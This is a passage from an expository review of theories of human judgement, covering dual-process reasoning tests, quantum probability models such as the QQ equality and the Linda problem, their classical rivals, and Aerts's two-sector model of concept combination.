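### One dimension or two

Memory researchers have had a similar argument. As *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* explains, two-process theorists hold that people recognise things either by a quick sense of familiarity or by slower recollection. They cite differences between items people say they "remember" and items they only "know" they have seen. Single-process theorists reply that both answers depend on memory strength alone, and that people require a stronger memory before saying "remember".

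The same reply works for reasoning. Experimenters often ask one group whether a conclusion must be true (deduction) and another whether it is plausible (induction). Validity usually makes more difference to the first group and believability more to the second, which looks like evidence of two processes. But suppose that both groups judge the same strength, and that people need a strength of 0 to call a conclusion plausible and 1.5 to call it necessary. With the usual bell-shaped variation, three arguments of increasing strength would give these acceptance rates:

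| Average strength | Accepted as plausible | Accepted as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7% |
| 1 | 84% | 31% |
| 2 | 98% | 69% |

From the first argument to the second, "plausible" answers rise by 34 points and "necessary" answers by 24. From the second to the third, "necessary" answers rise by 38 points and "plausible" answers by 14. An experimenter who compared the arguments in pairs might attribute one change to intuition and the other to logic, although the example has only one quantity.

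State-trace analysis avoids this mistake by using only the direction of change. The researcher plots one task's acceptance rate against the other's, with one point for each condition. If a single quantity determines both rates, any change of condition that raises one must raise the other or leave it unchanged, so the points lie on a curve that never falls. If one rate rises while the other falls, by more than chance would produce, a single quantity cannot explain the results.

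In 2018 Brett Hayes, Rachel Stephens and colleagues applied this test to three experiments in which they varied memory load or the time available and, in two of them, measured people's working memory. They found several of the dissociations that dual-process theorists cite. For example, validity mattered more for deduction, believability mattered more for induction, and people with less time were less sensitive to validity. Yet a single dimension was enough to explain the answers in all three experiments.

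Stephens, John Dunn and Hayes published a more demanding test in the same year. They expressed many single-process and dual-process models in terms of signal detection theory and tested them with signed difference analysis, which extends state-trace analysis to more than two measures. They used four measures, the rates of accepting valid and invalid arguments in each of the two tasks. Suppose that, from one condition to another, people doing deduction accept more valid arguments and fewer invalid ones, so their accuracy improves, while people doing induction accept fewer valid arguments and more invalid ones, so their accuracy falls. This combination is impossible if both tasks draw on the same strength, however people move their criteria.

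They applied the test to three sets of data:

- an experiment that Singmann and Klauer published in 2011 as evidence for two modes of reasoning
- a database of earlier experiments in which people judged arguments by deduction or induction
- a new experiment, designed to separate the models

Only one of the models that made testable predictions survived all three tests. It has one dimension of argument strength and a separate criterion for each task. All the testable models with two dimensions failed at least one test.

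This is strong evidence against certain dual-process models, but one dimension does not by itself refute two processes. An argument's strength could depend on one process based on belief and another based on logic. If people combined the two contributions in the same way in both tasks, the analysis would detect only the total. It would also find one dimension if every change of condition affected only one process. However, dual-process theorists would have to give up the claim, made by many of them, that deduction and induction draw on the two processes in clearly different proportions.

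Stephens and colleagues could not test a model with a separate strength and a separate criterion for each task. It includes the surviving one-dimensional model as the special case in which the two strengths are equal, so it can never fit worse. But it has four free quantities for four acceptance rates, so no pattern of results could rule it out. The case for the one-dimensional model is that it is simpler and that the data could have ruled it out.

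If the points had required two dimensions, that would not have established two processes either, because the second dimension might have reflected a change of criterion or a difference in how people understood the question. The number of dimensions is the number of quantities that vary separately across the conditions of an experiment. Dual-process theorists make claims about whether processes need working memory or run by themselves, and the number of dimensions can bear on those claims only with further assumptions.

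### One mechanism for both ways of deciding

Some recent modellers have tried to derive both ways of thinking from the same principle. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* presents a computer model that includes a network under pressure to keep its decision method simple, as measured by the number of bits needed to write that method down. When one piece of information is usually enough to decide, a network trained this way learns to ignore the rest, as people do when they use a rule of thumb. In this model, a heuristic is a decision method that has had to be short, so it differs from careful analysis in the number of bits needed to describe it. The model still has two parts, but the modellers did not have to build the heuristics into either of them.

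Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive* *process model*, tested directly whether instructions to think carefully make people use a different process. They asked 128 people to choose the better of two stocks 60 times, on the basis of predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was on the screen. They told 67 of them to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to take their time and reflect. One of the choices looked like this:

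| Expert's past accuracy | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | good | good |
| 87% | good | bad |
| 76% | bad | good |
| 60% | bad | good |

A person could reach a decision by any of several step-by-step strategies:

- **Take the best:** follow the most accurate expert who distinguishes between the stocks. This favours A.
- **Equal weights:** count the good predictions. This favours B, by three to two.
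- **Weighted sum:** weight each prediction by how far the expert's accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. This favours A very narrowly, because the second expert's 37 points outweigh the combined 36 of the last two.

The alternative is a network, similar to those Smolensky and Hinton had in mind, in which the experts and the two stocks are units that excite or inhibit one another. The model predicts that people choose the stock whose unit is more active once the network settles. It also predicts their confidence, from the difference in activity between the two stocks, and their response time, from the number of cycles the network takes to settle. These extra predictions make it easier to refute than a model that predicts only choices.

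Instructions to reflect changed how long people took and how consciously they felt they had decided, but not the distribution of strategies they used. The network described most people best in both groups. If deliberation meant following rules step by step, more of the people told to reflect should have used step-by-step strategies. Reflection brought people's choices closer to the answer that probability theory recommends. It also made their response times and confidence fit the network better, although researchers usually use such networks to explain intuition.

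Forst and Glöckner's result counts against the idea that careful thinkers switch to a different method of combining evidence. It is less relevant to the definition that Evans and Stanovich adopted in 2013, because the task kept all the information on the screen, which put little demand on working memory, and didn't require anyone to suppose something they believed to be false. Judging the cigarette syllogism requires both working memory and a supposition of that kind, and the network model as tested here cannot represent suppositions.

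## Quantum probability models of judgement, 2009 to the present

The models in the previous section differ in how many processes they attribute to people, but all use classical probability. Quantum models of judgement change the rules of probability. A few papers had suggested this in the 1990s, and the approach spread after 2009, when the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* published a special issue on it.

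In quantum physics, measuring one property can change the result of measuring another. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, argue that questions affect people in a similar way. In their view, people often have no ready-made answer to a question, so they work one out, and doing so changes their state of mind before the next question. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) point out that the physicist Niels Bohr took his term for this, complementarity, from psychology. William James had coined it, and the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin introduced Bohr to the idea.

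### The Linda problem in the plane

In the simplest version of the model, an arrow of length one on a flat page represents a person's beliefs about Linda. Quantum modellers call this arrow the state vector. Each answer to a question is a line through the arrow's starting point, and the lines for "yes" and "no" to the same question are at right angles. The arrow's projection onto an answer's line runs from the starting point to the foot of the perpendicular from the arrow's tip. The squared length of the projection is the probability of that answer. By Pythagoras's theorem, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to one.

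Suppose that the state vector points at 0°, the line for "feminist" lies at 30° and the line for "bank teller" lies at 80°. These angles are only illustrative. The projection onto a line at an angle θ to the arrow has length cos θ, so the calculation runs as follows:

1. The probability that Linda is a bank teller is cos² 80°, or about 0.03.
2. The probability that she is a feminist is cos² 30°, or 0.75.
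3. If the person concludes that Linda is a feminist, the state vector moves onto the "feminist" line and returns to length one. This step corresponds to conditional probability in the classical theory.
4. The "bank teller" line is now only 50° away, so the probability that she is a bank teller has become cos² 50°, or about 0.41.
5. The probability of "feminist, then bank teller" is 0.75 × 0.41, or about 0.31.

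The sequence "feminist, then bank teller" is about ten times as probable as "bank teller" alone, so the model reproduces the conjunction fallacy.

No line on the page stands for "feminist and bank teller". Once the state vector lies on the "feminist" line, the person has no definite answer to the question about bank tellers, and vice versa. Questions like these are incompatible, so the person has to answer them one at a time, and the order changes the probabilities. A state vector that lies on neither the "yes" line nor the "no" line for a question is a superposition of the two, so the person has no definite answer until asked. If both questions share one set of axes, they are compatible, order makes no difference, and the quantum rules give the same results as classical probability.

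### Interference

A person can conclude that Linda is a bank teller by two routes, one through "feminist" and one through "not a feminist". The second route has a probability of cos² 60° × cos² 40°, or about 0.15. Classical probability adds the probabilities of the two routes, which gives 0.31 + 0.15 = 0.46. The quantum model gives the same total if the person first decides whether Linda is a feminist. If the person leaves that question open, the model adds the projections and then squares the sum. Along the "bank teller" line, the route through "feminist" contributes 0.557 and the route through "not a feminist" contributes −0.383, because it points in the opposite direction. The sum is 0.174, and its square, the probability that Linda is a bank teller, is about 0.03.

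The interference term is the difference between the two ways of calculating:

p(teller) = p(feminist, then teller) + p(not feminist, then teller) + interference

0.03 ≈ 0.31 + 0.15 − 0.43

The fallacy appears whenever the interference is negative and larger in size than the probability of the route through "not a feminist". Busemeyer and colleagues justify the negative sign by suggesting that the features people associate with a feminist bank teller point in a different direction from those they associate with a non-feminist one.

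### From the drawing to a theory of judgement

The full model can have as many dimensions as necessary. Suppose a person thinks about feminism together with age and sexual orientation, with two possibilities for each, and about work in terms of four occupations and two salary levels. Each topic has eight combinations. Classical probability requires considering both topics at once, which takes 64 combinations, but a person can represent both in a single eight-dimensional space by switching between two sets of axes. Busemeyer and colleagues think people do this when they have rarely thought about two topics together.

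They also use the geometry to make two older ideas more exact. Representativeness becomes the projection, which measures how fully the category "feminist" captures the person's beliefs about Linda. Availability, the ease with which something comes to mind, explains step 4. Thinking of Linda simply as a feminist drops many details of the story, and it is easier to imagine some feminist working in a bank than to imagine Linda doing so.

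The geometry alone does not produce the fallacy, because taking the questions in the other order gives a probability of only 0.03 × 0.41, or 0.01. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore add an assumption that is not part of quantum theory. When two questions have no natural order, people start with the likelier one. The model then makes several predictions:

- **The likelier statement sets a limit.** A conjunction can seem more probable than its less likely part, but never more probable than its likelier part. Average judgements mostly obey this limit, with occasional exceptions when both parts are very likely.
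- **Judging the unlikely statement first should reduce the fallacy**, because it makes people start from the wrong end. In a 2003 experiment by Stephanie Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, people who judged the conjunction first gave it 0.26, against 0.18 for the unlikely statement. People who judged the unlikely statement first gave it 0.14 and the conjunction 0.17, a difference small enough to be chance.
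- **The fallacy should vanish for contradictions.** The model gives "A and not A" a probability of zero. A rival theory, on which people average the probabilities of the two parts, gives it a middling value. Conjunction errors do become much rarer when the two statements exclude each other.

Another of the model's predictions fits the data less well. In the model, as in classical probability, a conjunction cannot be more probable than the corresponding conditional, so "feminist and bank teller" cannot exceed "bank teller, given that she is a feminist". In a 1988 study that asked about rain and temperature in Seattle, people gave the conjunction a probability of 0.61 and the conditional only 0.47. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the condition, since they gave the unlikely event almost the same probability whether or not the condition was stated. Results from other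 stories are mixed.

The same angles also produce the disjunction fallacy, in which people judge "feminist or bank teller" to be less probable than "feminist". The model treats "or" as the denial of "neither". The probability of "not a bank teller, then not a feminist" is 0.97 × 0.41, or 0.40, which leaves 0.60 for the disjunction. The table compares the drawing with average judgements from a 1984 study by Morier and Borgida:

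| Statement about Linda | Illustrative angles | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Bank teller | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The order is right, but the last figure is much too low. Changing the angles does not solve the problem, because angles that match 0.83 and 0.26 for the single statements give 0.56 for the conjunction, or 0.01 if the two lines are on opposite sides of the state vector. A two-dimensional model is too simple to fit real judgements, so the modellers need extra dimensions, which also give them more freedom to fit the data.

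### The order of evidence

If the order of questions matters, the order of evidence should matter too. In a 1998 study, 315 physicians estimated the chance that a patient had an infection. Their average estimate started at 0.67. Among those who saw the history and physical examination first, it rose to 0.78 and then fell to 0.51 after the laboratory tests. Among those who saw the same information in the opposite order, it fell to 0.44 and then rose to 0.59. Bayes' rule gives the same final answer in either order.

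Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer ran a larger experiment in which 291 students judged the guilt of defendants in invented criminal cases, hearing the prosecution and the defence in different orders. The quantum model treats the two sides as incompatible points of view, so a juror has to turn from one to the other. Its rival was an averaging model, in which people start from their current estimate and average in each new piece of evidence. These are the final estimates of the probability of guilt:

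| Order of evidence | Students | Quantum model | Averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prosecution, strong defence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Strong defence, strong prosecution | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Weak prosecution, weak defence | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Weak defence, weak prosecution | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

In quantum models, stating an opinion should also change later judgements, even if the person learns nothing new. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, give the example of an investor whose client asks for a prediction just before some news arrives. Bayesian theory doesn't require her beliefs to change because she made a prediction, but in the quantum model the prediction can change her state vector. A 1999 study of legal reasoning similarly found that people re-evaluated the arguments to fit their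 verdict after reaching it. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025), study both this effect and the effect of the order of evidence on legal judgements.

### Question order and the QQ equality

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. When each question came first, 50% said yes about Clinton and 68% about Gore. When each came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

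Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, looked at the pairs of answers from people who said either yes or no to both questions:

| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |

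All four rows change with the order, yet the share of people who gave one "yes" and one "no" is just over 22% in both columns. The quantum model requires this. For any two questions A and B, it implies the "QQ equality" (short for "quantum question"):

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

In a two-dimensional model, the first answer leaves the state vector on that question's "yes" or "no" line. If the "yes" lines for A and B are 50° apart, so are the "no" lines. The chance that the second answer matches the first is therefore cos² 50°, whatever the first answer was and whichever question came first.

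The proof for any number of dimensions takes a little algebra. Let A and B stand for projecting a vector onto "yes" to each question, and let I stand for leaving the vector as it is, so that I − A projects onto "no" to question A. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so AA = A. If S is the state vector, the probability of "yes" to A and then to B is the squared length of BAS. That equals the inner product of S and ABAS, which, for real numbers, means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. The combinations for matching answers, with A asked first, are:

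- yes to both: ABA
- no to both: (I − A)(I − B)(I − A) = I − A − B + AB + BA − ABA
- total: I − A − B + AB + BA

In the quantum model, the formula for the probability of matching answers to questions A and B is unchanged when A and B are swapped, so matching answers are equally probable in both orders. Differing answers must therefore also be equally probable in both orders, which is the QQ equality. It holds for every state vector and every pair of projections, so the prediction has no free parameters. A Bayesian model can describe order effects by treating the order as additional information, but this does not constrain the results and so does not predict the equality.

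Wang and Busemeyer tested the prediction on four Gallup polls and two experiments of their own. The two sides differed by 0.3 percentage points for Clinton and Gore, 0.3 points for questions about the honesty of the politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, and 1.9 points for questions about racial hostility. In the experiments, each with about 220 people, the differences were 7.6 and 4.3 points, but with samples that small they could have been due to chance.

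The fourth poll, on whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, violated the equality by 15 points, far more than chance would explain. Wang and Busemeyer attribute this to the background interviewers gave on each player just before asking about him. The equality assumes that only the first answer changes the person's state before the second question, but here the new information changed it too. The explanation is reasonable, but surveys can refute the theory only if researchers decide which ones meet the condition before seeing the results.

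Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, then tested the equality on 70 national surveys in the United States, each with 651 to 3,006 people. Inside Science, a news service, reports that 66 of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and four from Gallup. It also reports that the equality failed, as the team expected, in a survey that put a third question between the other two. In the 70 surveys, when one order produced more "yes, then no" answers, it tended to produce correspondingly fewer "no, then yes" answers. The correlation between the two changes was −0.82, and the data points lay close to the predicted line. This pattern matters because a survey with no order effect satisfies the equality trivially.

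*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) reports that tests using perception and memory tasks have also confirmed the equality. The equality is the best evidence for the quantum approach because few theories in psychology predict an exact number before anyone has collected data.

### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the sure-thing principle in 1954. It holds that if someone would prefer one option to another whichever way an uncertain event turned out, they should also prefer it before they know the outcome. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested the principle in 1992 with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The cooperation rate was 3% when players knew that their opponent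 had defected, 16% when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

Under classical probability, the last figure should lie between the other two, because an opponent must either have cooperated or defected. *A quantum probability explanation for violations of "rational" decision theory* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2009) attributes the violation to interference. A player who does not know the opponent's move is in a superposition of the two possibilities, and the routes to cooperation through each can reinforce one another. This cannot happen when the player knows the move, because there is only one route. Pothos and Busemeyer derived the size of the interference from the game's payoffs and from cognitive dissonance, people's tendency to bring their beliefs and actions into line.

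However, interference can raise the rate of cooperation only so far. Suppose that the player's uncertainty is a superposition of the two states of knowing the opponent's move, and that the same process leads from any state to a choice. If *w* is the probability that the opponent has defected, the highest possible rate of cooperation is (√(0.03*w*) + √(0.16(1 − *w*)))², which never exceeds 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19. The observed 37% is almost twice that, so interference alone cannot produce Shafir and Tversky's figures. Players who do not know the opponent's move would also have to think about the game differently in some other way.

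Another experiment, by Busemeyer, Wang and a colleague, leaves more room for interference. People saw faces and chose to "attack" or "withdraw". In one condition, they first had to say whether the face belonged to a "good guy" or a "bad guy". For one type of face, they answered "bad" 83% of the time. They attacked 63% of the faces they called "bad" and 41% of those they called "good", for a total attack rate of 59%. People who did not have to classify the face attacked 69% of the time, more often than people who had just called it bad. In the quantum model, people who need not classify the face can leave the question open, so the two routes to attacking, through "good" and through "bad", interfere. A classical model can produce the same gap if it allows people to change their minds about the category before they act.

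Busemeyer and Wang answer the common objection that quantum models fit such results only because they are more flexible. They cite a Bayes factor comparison, which penalises flexible models and strongly favoured a quantum model over one of the most successful traditional models of decision making.

### Reciprocity and repeated answers

The two-dimensional model, in which each answer is a line on a flat page, also predicts reciprocity. Someone who has said yes to A should be exactly as likely to say yes to B as someone who has said yes to B is to say yes to A, because the angle between the two "yes" lines is the same in both directions. The Clinton–Gore poll contradicts this. Of the people who were asked about Clinton first and said yes, 92% then said yes to Gore, but only 74% of those who were asked about Gore first and said yes then said yes to Clinton.

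Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, used predictions about question order to test the quantum account of problems like Linda's. If the fallacy comes from incompatible questions, people's answers to the same two questions should depend on which is asked first. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues devised and ran three tests of this kind, and the results disagreed with the models.

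Wang and Busemeyer had already limited reciprocity to models in which each answer is a single line. In more dimensions, an answer can be a plane or something larger. The QQ equality still holds in that case, so the failure of reciprocity rules out the simplest models but not the general one. A 2018 study by James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood, reported by Pothos and Busemeyer (2022) in *Quantum Cognition*, supports the link between the fallacy and question order. Yearsley and Trueblood found order effects and conjunction fallacies together, and the fallacies were no larger than the quantum model allows.

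Repeated questions are a greater difficulty. Suppose a person says Linda is a feminist, then says she is a bank teller, and then hears the first question again. In the drawing, the state vector lies on the "bank teller" line, 50° from "feminist", so there is a 59% chance that the person will contradict their first answer. Most people would repeat it. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) shows that the conventional theory cannot produce both repeated answers and order effects for the same pair of questions. If the second question never disturbs the answer to the first, the two questions are compatible, and compatible questions have no order effects.

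One response is to change how an answer affects the state. In the standard theory, an answer always projects the state. A quantum instrument is a more general rule that gives the probability of each answer and the resulting state without requiring a projection. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, used instruments to combine order effects with repeated answers. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues compare three such models on a set of puzzling findings about question order. Alongside the person's beliefs, their models include an environment that can keep an imperfect record of earlier answers.

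The proof of the QQ equality relies on projection, so a model built from instruments does not satisfy the equality automatically. The modeller has to choose instruments that satisfy it, so the equality is no longer a prediction of the theory alone.

### Classical rivals

Katya Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi objected to the quantum account of the conjunction fallacy in a 2013 commentary on *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?* by Pothos and Busemeyer. They argue that people respond to how strongly the description supports the added detail, not to how probable the detail is. In one of their experiments, people read that someone had a degree in violin performance. Many judged "an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons" to be more probable than "an expert mountaineer", but few judged "an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella" to be more probable, although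 owning an umbrella is more probable than giving music lessons. A quantum modeller could reply that the questions about mountaineering and owning an umbrella are compatible, so they don't interfere, but without an independent test of compatibility this reply only describes the result.

Pothos and Busemeyer offer a partial test in their 2022 review, citing evidence that people are more likely to treat questions as incompatible when the combination is unfamiliar or they make little effort. This would explain the results for the Linda problem better than those of a 2004 study in which people judged a Scandinavian to be more likely to have both blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair. Hair and eye colour are familiar and easy to observe together, and Pothos and Busemeyer concede that treating them as incompatible would be a mistake.

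Classical probability can also produce the QQ equality. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* takes up a challenge from Wang and colleagues to explain the equality classically, and does so with "repeat-choice" models. In the simplest model, each person has fixed opinions on both questions, but some people repeat their first answer on the second question. Those people never give differing answers, and the rest give differing answers equally often in either order, so the equality holds exactly.

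A model like this fits the Clinton–Gore figures well. If a third of people repeated their first answer, support for Clinton among those who answered both questions would rise from 53% when he came first to 61% when he came second, close to the actual 59%. Support for Gore would fall from 76% to 69%, and the actual figure was 67%. So although the equality rules out many classical models, it cannot prove that judgement follows quantum rules. Repetition alone can only narrow the gap in support between the two politicians, but the gap widened in the poll about Gingrich and Dole, so a classical account of all the surveys needs more than repetition.

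A more general rival theory adds random error to classical probability. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) cites work by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, who derive order effects this way. In their theory, people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting, and they miscount each example with probability *d*. The average estimate for an event with true probability *p* is therefore *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*d*. If *d* is 0.2, an event with a true probability of 0.05 gets an average estimate of 0.23, and a conjunction that includes it, with a true probability of 0.04, gets 0.22. These averages are so close that random variation will often make the conjunction seem more likely than the event.

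It should not do so more than about half the time, but far more than half of Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the conjunction, so the theory assumes that conjunctions are noisier than single statements. If *d* is 0.3 for the conjunction, the average estimate of its probability rises to 0.32.

Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, compared the noise theory with the quantum model in four experiments. The quantum model predicts that people's estimates will satisfy certain equations of probability theory. The noise theory predicts a particular deviation from them, which the experiments found. The experiments also tested conjunctions in which one event causes the other. In the quantum model, people consider the cause first, so the conjunction can never seem more probable than the cause alone. Yet people judged the conjunction more probable than the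 cause as often as they judged it more probable than the effect. This result counts against the assumption Busemeyer and colleagues added to quantum theory about which event people consider first, but not against the quantum rules themselves.

Quantum modellers have since also added noise to their models. *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) presents the quantum sequential sampler, which allows for both Bayesian and quantum reasoning. One part of the model supplies a subjective probability, and another describes how the person gathers evidence over time before reporting a number. Earlier quantum models treated the subjective probability and the reported number as the same thing.

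Huang and colleagues compared their model with the leading Bayesian rival, the Bayesian Sampler. In that model, people imagine a few examples and move their estimate towards the middle of the scale to allow for the small sample. The comparison used a new experiment, which produced one of the largest datasets on probability judgement. The experiment showed that people systematically overestimate probabilities, which no existing model had predicted. Huang and colleagues argue that their model describes such judgements more accurately. But the two models differ in their sampling process as well as their probability rules, so a better fit would not by itself show that the quantum rules were responsible.

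## Aerts's two superposed layers of thought, 2008 to the present

The quantum models in the previous section describe a single way of judging. Diederik Aerts and his colleagues use similar mathematics but hold that people think in two ways at once. One follows the rules of logic, while the other treats a combination such as "fruits and vegetables" as a new concept with its own good and bad examples. The theory grew out of experiments on how people combine concepts.

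### Hampton's findings on combined concepts

In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. The psychologist James Hampton found a similar pattern for membership in 1988. He asked people whether items belonged to each of two concepts and to a combination of them. The proportion who say yes is the item's membership weight. Aerts and D'Hooghe discuss three of his results for combinations with "or":

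| Item | Concepts | First concept | Second concept | "First or second" | Range that logic allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumpkin | Fruits, vegetables | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.925 | 0.80–1 |
| Ashtray | Home furnishings, furniture | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70–1 |
| Olive | Fruits, vegetables | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50–0.60 |

Anyone who calls an ashtray furniture should also accept it as "home furnishings or furniture", so the weight for the combination should be at least as high as the weight for each part. The ashtray's weight is too low. Anyone who rejects an olive both as a fruit and as a vegetable should also reject it as "fruits or vegetables", so the weight for the combination should be no higher than the sum of the weights for the parts. The olive's weight is higher, and at least 20% of people must have accepted it as "fruits or vegetables" while rejecting it both as a fruit and as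 a vegetable.

Hampton found that some items had a higher weight for a combination with "and" than for one of its parts. Psychologists call this overextension. It breaks the same rule as the conjunction fallacy, but for membership in a concept instead of probability. In 1997 he also found overextension in phrases with "not", such as "tools which are not weapons". Alxatib and Pelletier reported in 2011 that many people accept "tall and not tall" as a description of someone of medium height.

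### The logical and conceptual layers

Aerts and D'Hooghe explain these results with two layers of thought. In the classical logical layer, a person might reason that an apple is certainly a fruit and therefore certainly "a fruit or a vegetable". If people's answers differ, it is because of factors in each decision that researchers don't know about, and classical probability can describe that ignorance.

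In the quantum conceptual layer, the person judges "fruits or vegetables" as a whole. People hesitate over whether olives are fruits or vegetables, so olives are good examples of the combination and poor examples of each part. Aerts and D'Hooghe call the appearance of such a new concept emergence. They think this kind of thought is as well organised as logic, but that scientists have overlooked its structure because they assumed it was intuitive and irrational.

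They also cite two experiments on other subjects. Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter described a student called Danielle, a sensitive and introspective young woman who had secretly written poetry at school. Although literature is one of the humanities, 82% of people thought she was more likely to study literature than humanities, and 75% preferred to bet on literature. For subjects that suited her less well, 45% thought physics more probable than natural sciences, and only 27% preferred to bet on it. Aerts and D'Hooghe conclude that people treat "humanities" as a concept in its own right and not as a list of subjects. But representativeness, which Aerts and D'Hooghe count among the signs of conceptual thought, also explains the result. The experiment supports a role for similarity but gives no reason to describe it with quantum mathematics.

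In the other experiment, students imagine that they have just taken a hard exam and can buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. In Tversky and Shafir's original study, 54% bought the holiday if they knew that they had passed and 57% if they knew that they had failed, but only 32% did if they did not yet know. They could also pay $5 to keep the offer open until the result arrived. Maria Bagassi and Laura Macchi showed in 2007 that the drop disappears without the $5 option. Aerts and D'Hooghe take this as evidence that the whole situation shapes the choice. But it is awkward for quantum models that explain such effects by interference between the unknown outcomes, since the result was just as unknown in Bagassi and Macchi's version.

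### Interference between concepts

Aerts and Sozzo (2012), in *Quantum Interference in Cognition*, worked out the conceptual layer for Hampton's data on 24 foods. They converted his results into the probability that a person would pick each food as a good example of fruits, of vegetables, or of "fruits or vegetables".

In this model, each concept is a state vector. The arrows for "fruits" and "vegetables" are at right angles, and the arrow for "fruits or vegetables" lies halfway between them. The probability of a food is again the squared length of a projection, here onto the part of the space that belongs to that food. If the projections of "fruits" and "vegetables" are *a* and *b*, the projection of the combination is (*a* + *b*)/√2, and its squared length is:

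½|*a*|² + ½|*b*|² + interference

The first two terms are the average of the probabilities for fruits and for vegetables. The interference depends on the lengths of *a* and *b* and on a phase angle between them.

Mushrooms have a probability of 0.0140 as fruits and 0.0545 as vegetables, which average 0.0342. The probability for "fruits or vegetables" is 0.0604, so interference must add 0.0262, which requires a phase angle of 18.7°. Aerts and Sozzo chose a separate angle for each food in this way, so the model fits the data exactly by construction. It could still have failed, because the interference for mushrooms cannot exceed √(0.0140 × 0.0545), or 0.0276, and every other food has a similar limit. All 24 foods stayed within their limits, though this was not a hard test.

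### The experiment of 2015

Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2015), in *Quantum Structure of Negation and Conjunction in Human Thought*, collected new data on "and" and "not" together. They asked 40 colleagues and friends about four pairs of concepts that Hampton had used: home furnishings and furniture, spices and herbs, pets and farmyard animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each pair, people rated 24 items from −3 (clearly not a member) to +3 (clearly a member). The researchers counted a positive rating as a yes, a negative one as a no and a zero as half a yes. Each person made 1,152 judgements.

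Every item therefore has eight weights, for the two concepts, their negations and the four combinations of these. The olive has a weight of 0.53 as a fruit, 0.63 as a vegetable, 0.47 as not a fruit and 0.44 as not a vegetable. For the combinations, the weights are:

| | Vegetable | Not vegetable |
|---|---|---|
| **Fruit** | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| **Not fruit** | 0.51 | 0.36 |

In classical probability, each item falls into exactly one of these four boxes. Aerts and colleagues proved that the eight weights fit classical probability if and only if they meet five conditions. The two boxes in each row must add up to the weight for that row, the two boxes in each column must add up to the weight for that column, and all four must add up to 1. The olive fails all five:

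| Condition | Expected | Sum of the boxes | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.53 | 0.99 | −0.46 |
| Vegetable | 0.63 | 1.16 | −0.53 |
| Not fruit | 0.47 | 0.87 | −0.40 |
| Not vegetable | 0.44 | 0.70 | −0.26 |
| All four boxes | 1 | 1.86 | −0.86 |

*A New Fundamental Evidence of Non-Classical Structure in the Combination of Natural Concepts* reports average deviations over all 96 items of −0.42 for the first concept, −0.43 for the second, −0.35 and −0.33 for their negations, and −0.81 for the four boxes together. Aerts and colleagues had not expected such a regular pattern. They wrote that it "inescapably proves" that human thought does not follow classical probability, and that it reveals how the mind forms concepts.

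People treated "not" almost classically when it stood alone, but they departed more clearly from classical logic when concepts were joined by "and". For "not" alone, the average deviations imply that the weights for a concept and its negation add up to about 1.04 or 1.05, where logic requires 1.

### The two-sector model

Aerts and colleagues model these data with a two-sector Fock space. Physicists use Fock spaces for systems in which the number of particles can change, with one sector for each number. In their model, the number is how many copies of the item the person has in mind.

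- **Sector 1, emergent thought.** The person considers one olive and judges whether it belongs to the new concept "fruits and vegetables". The weight is the average of the two single weights plus interference, as in the 2012 model.
- **Sector 2, logical thought.** The person considers two copies of the olive, and judges whether one is a fruit and the other is a vegetable. The four combinations obey the five classical conditions.

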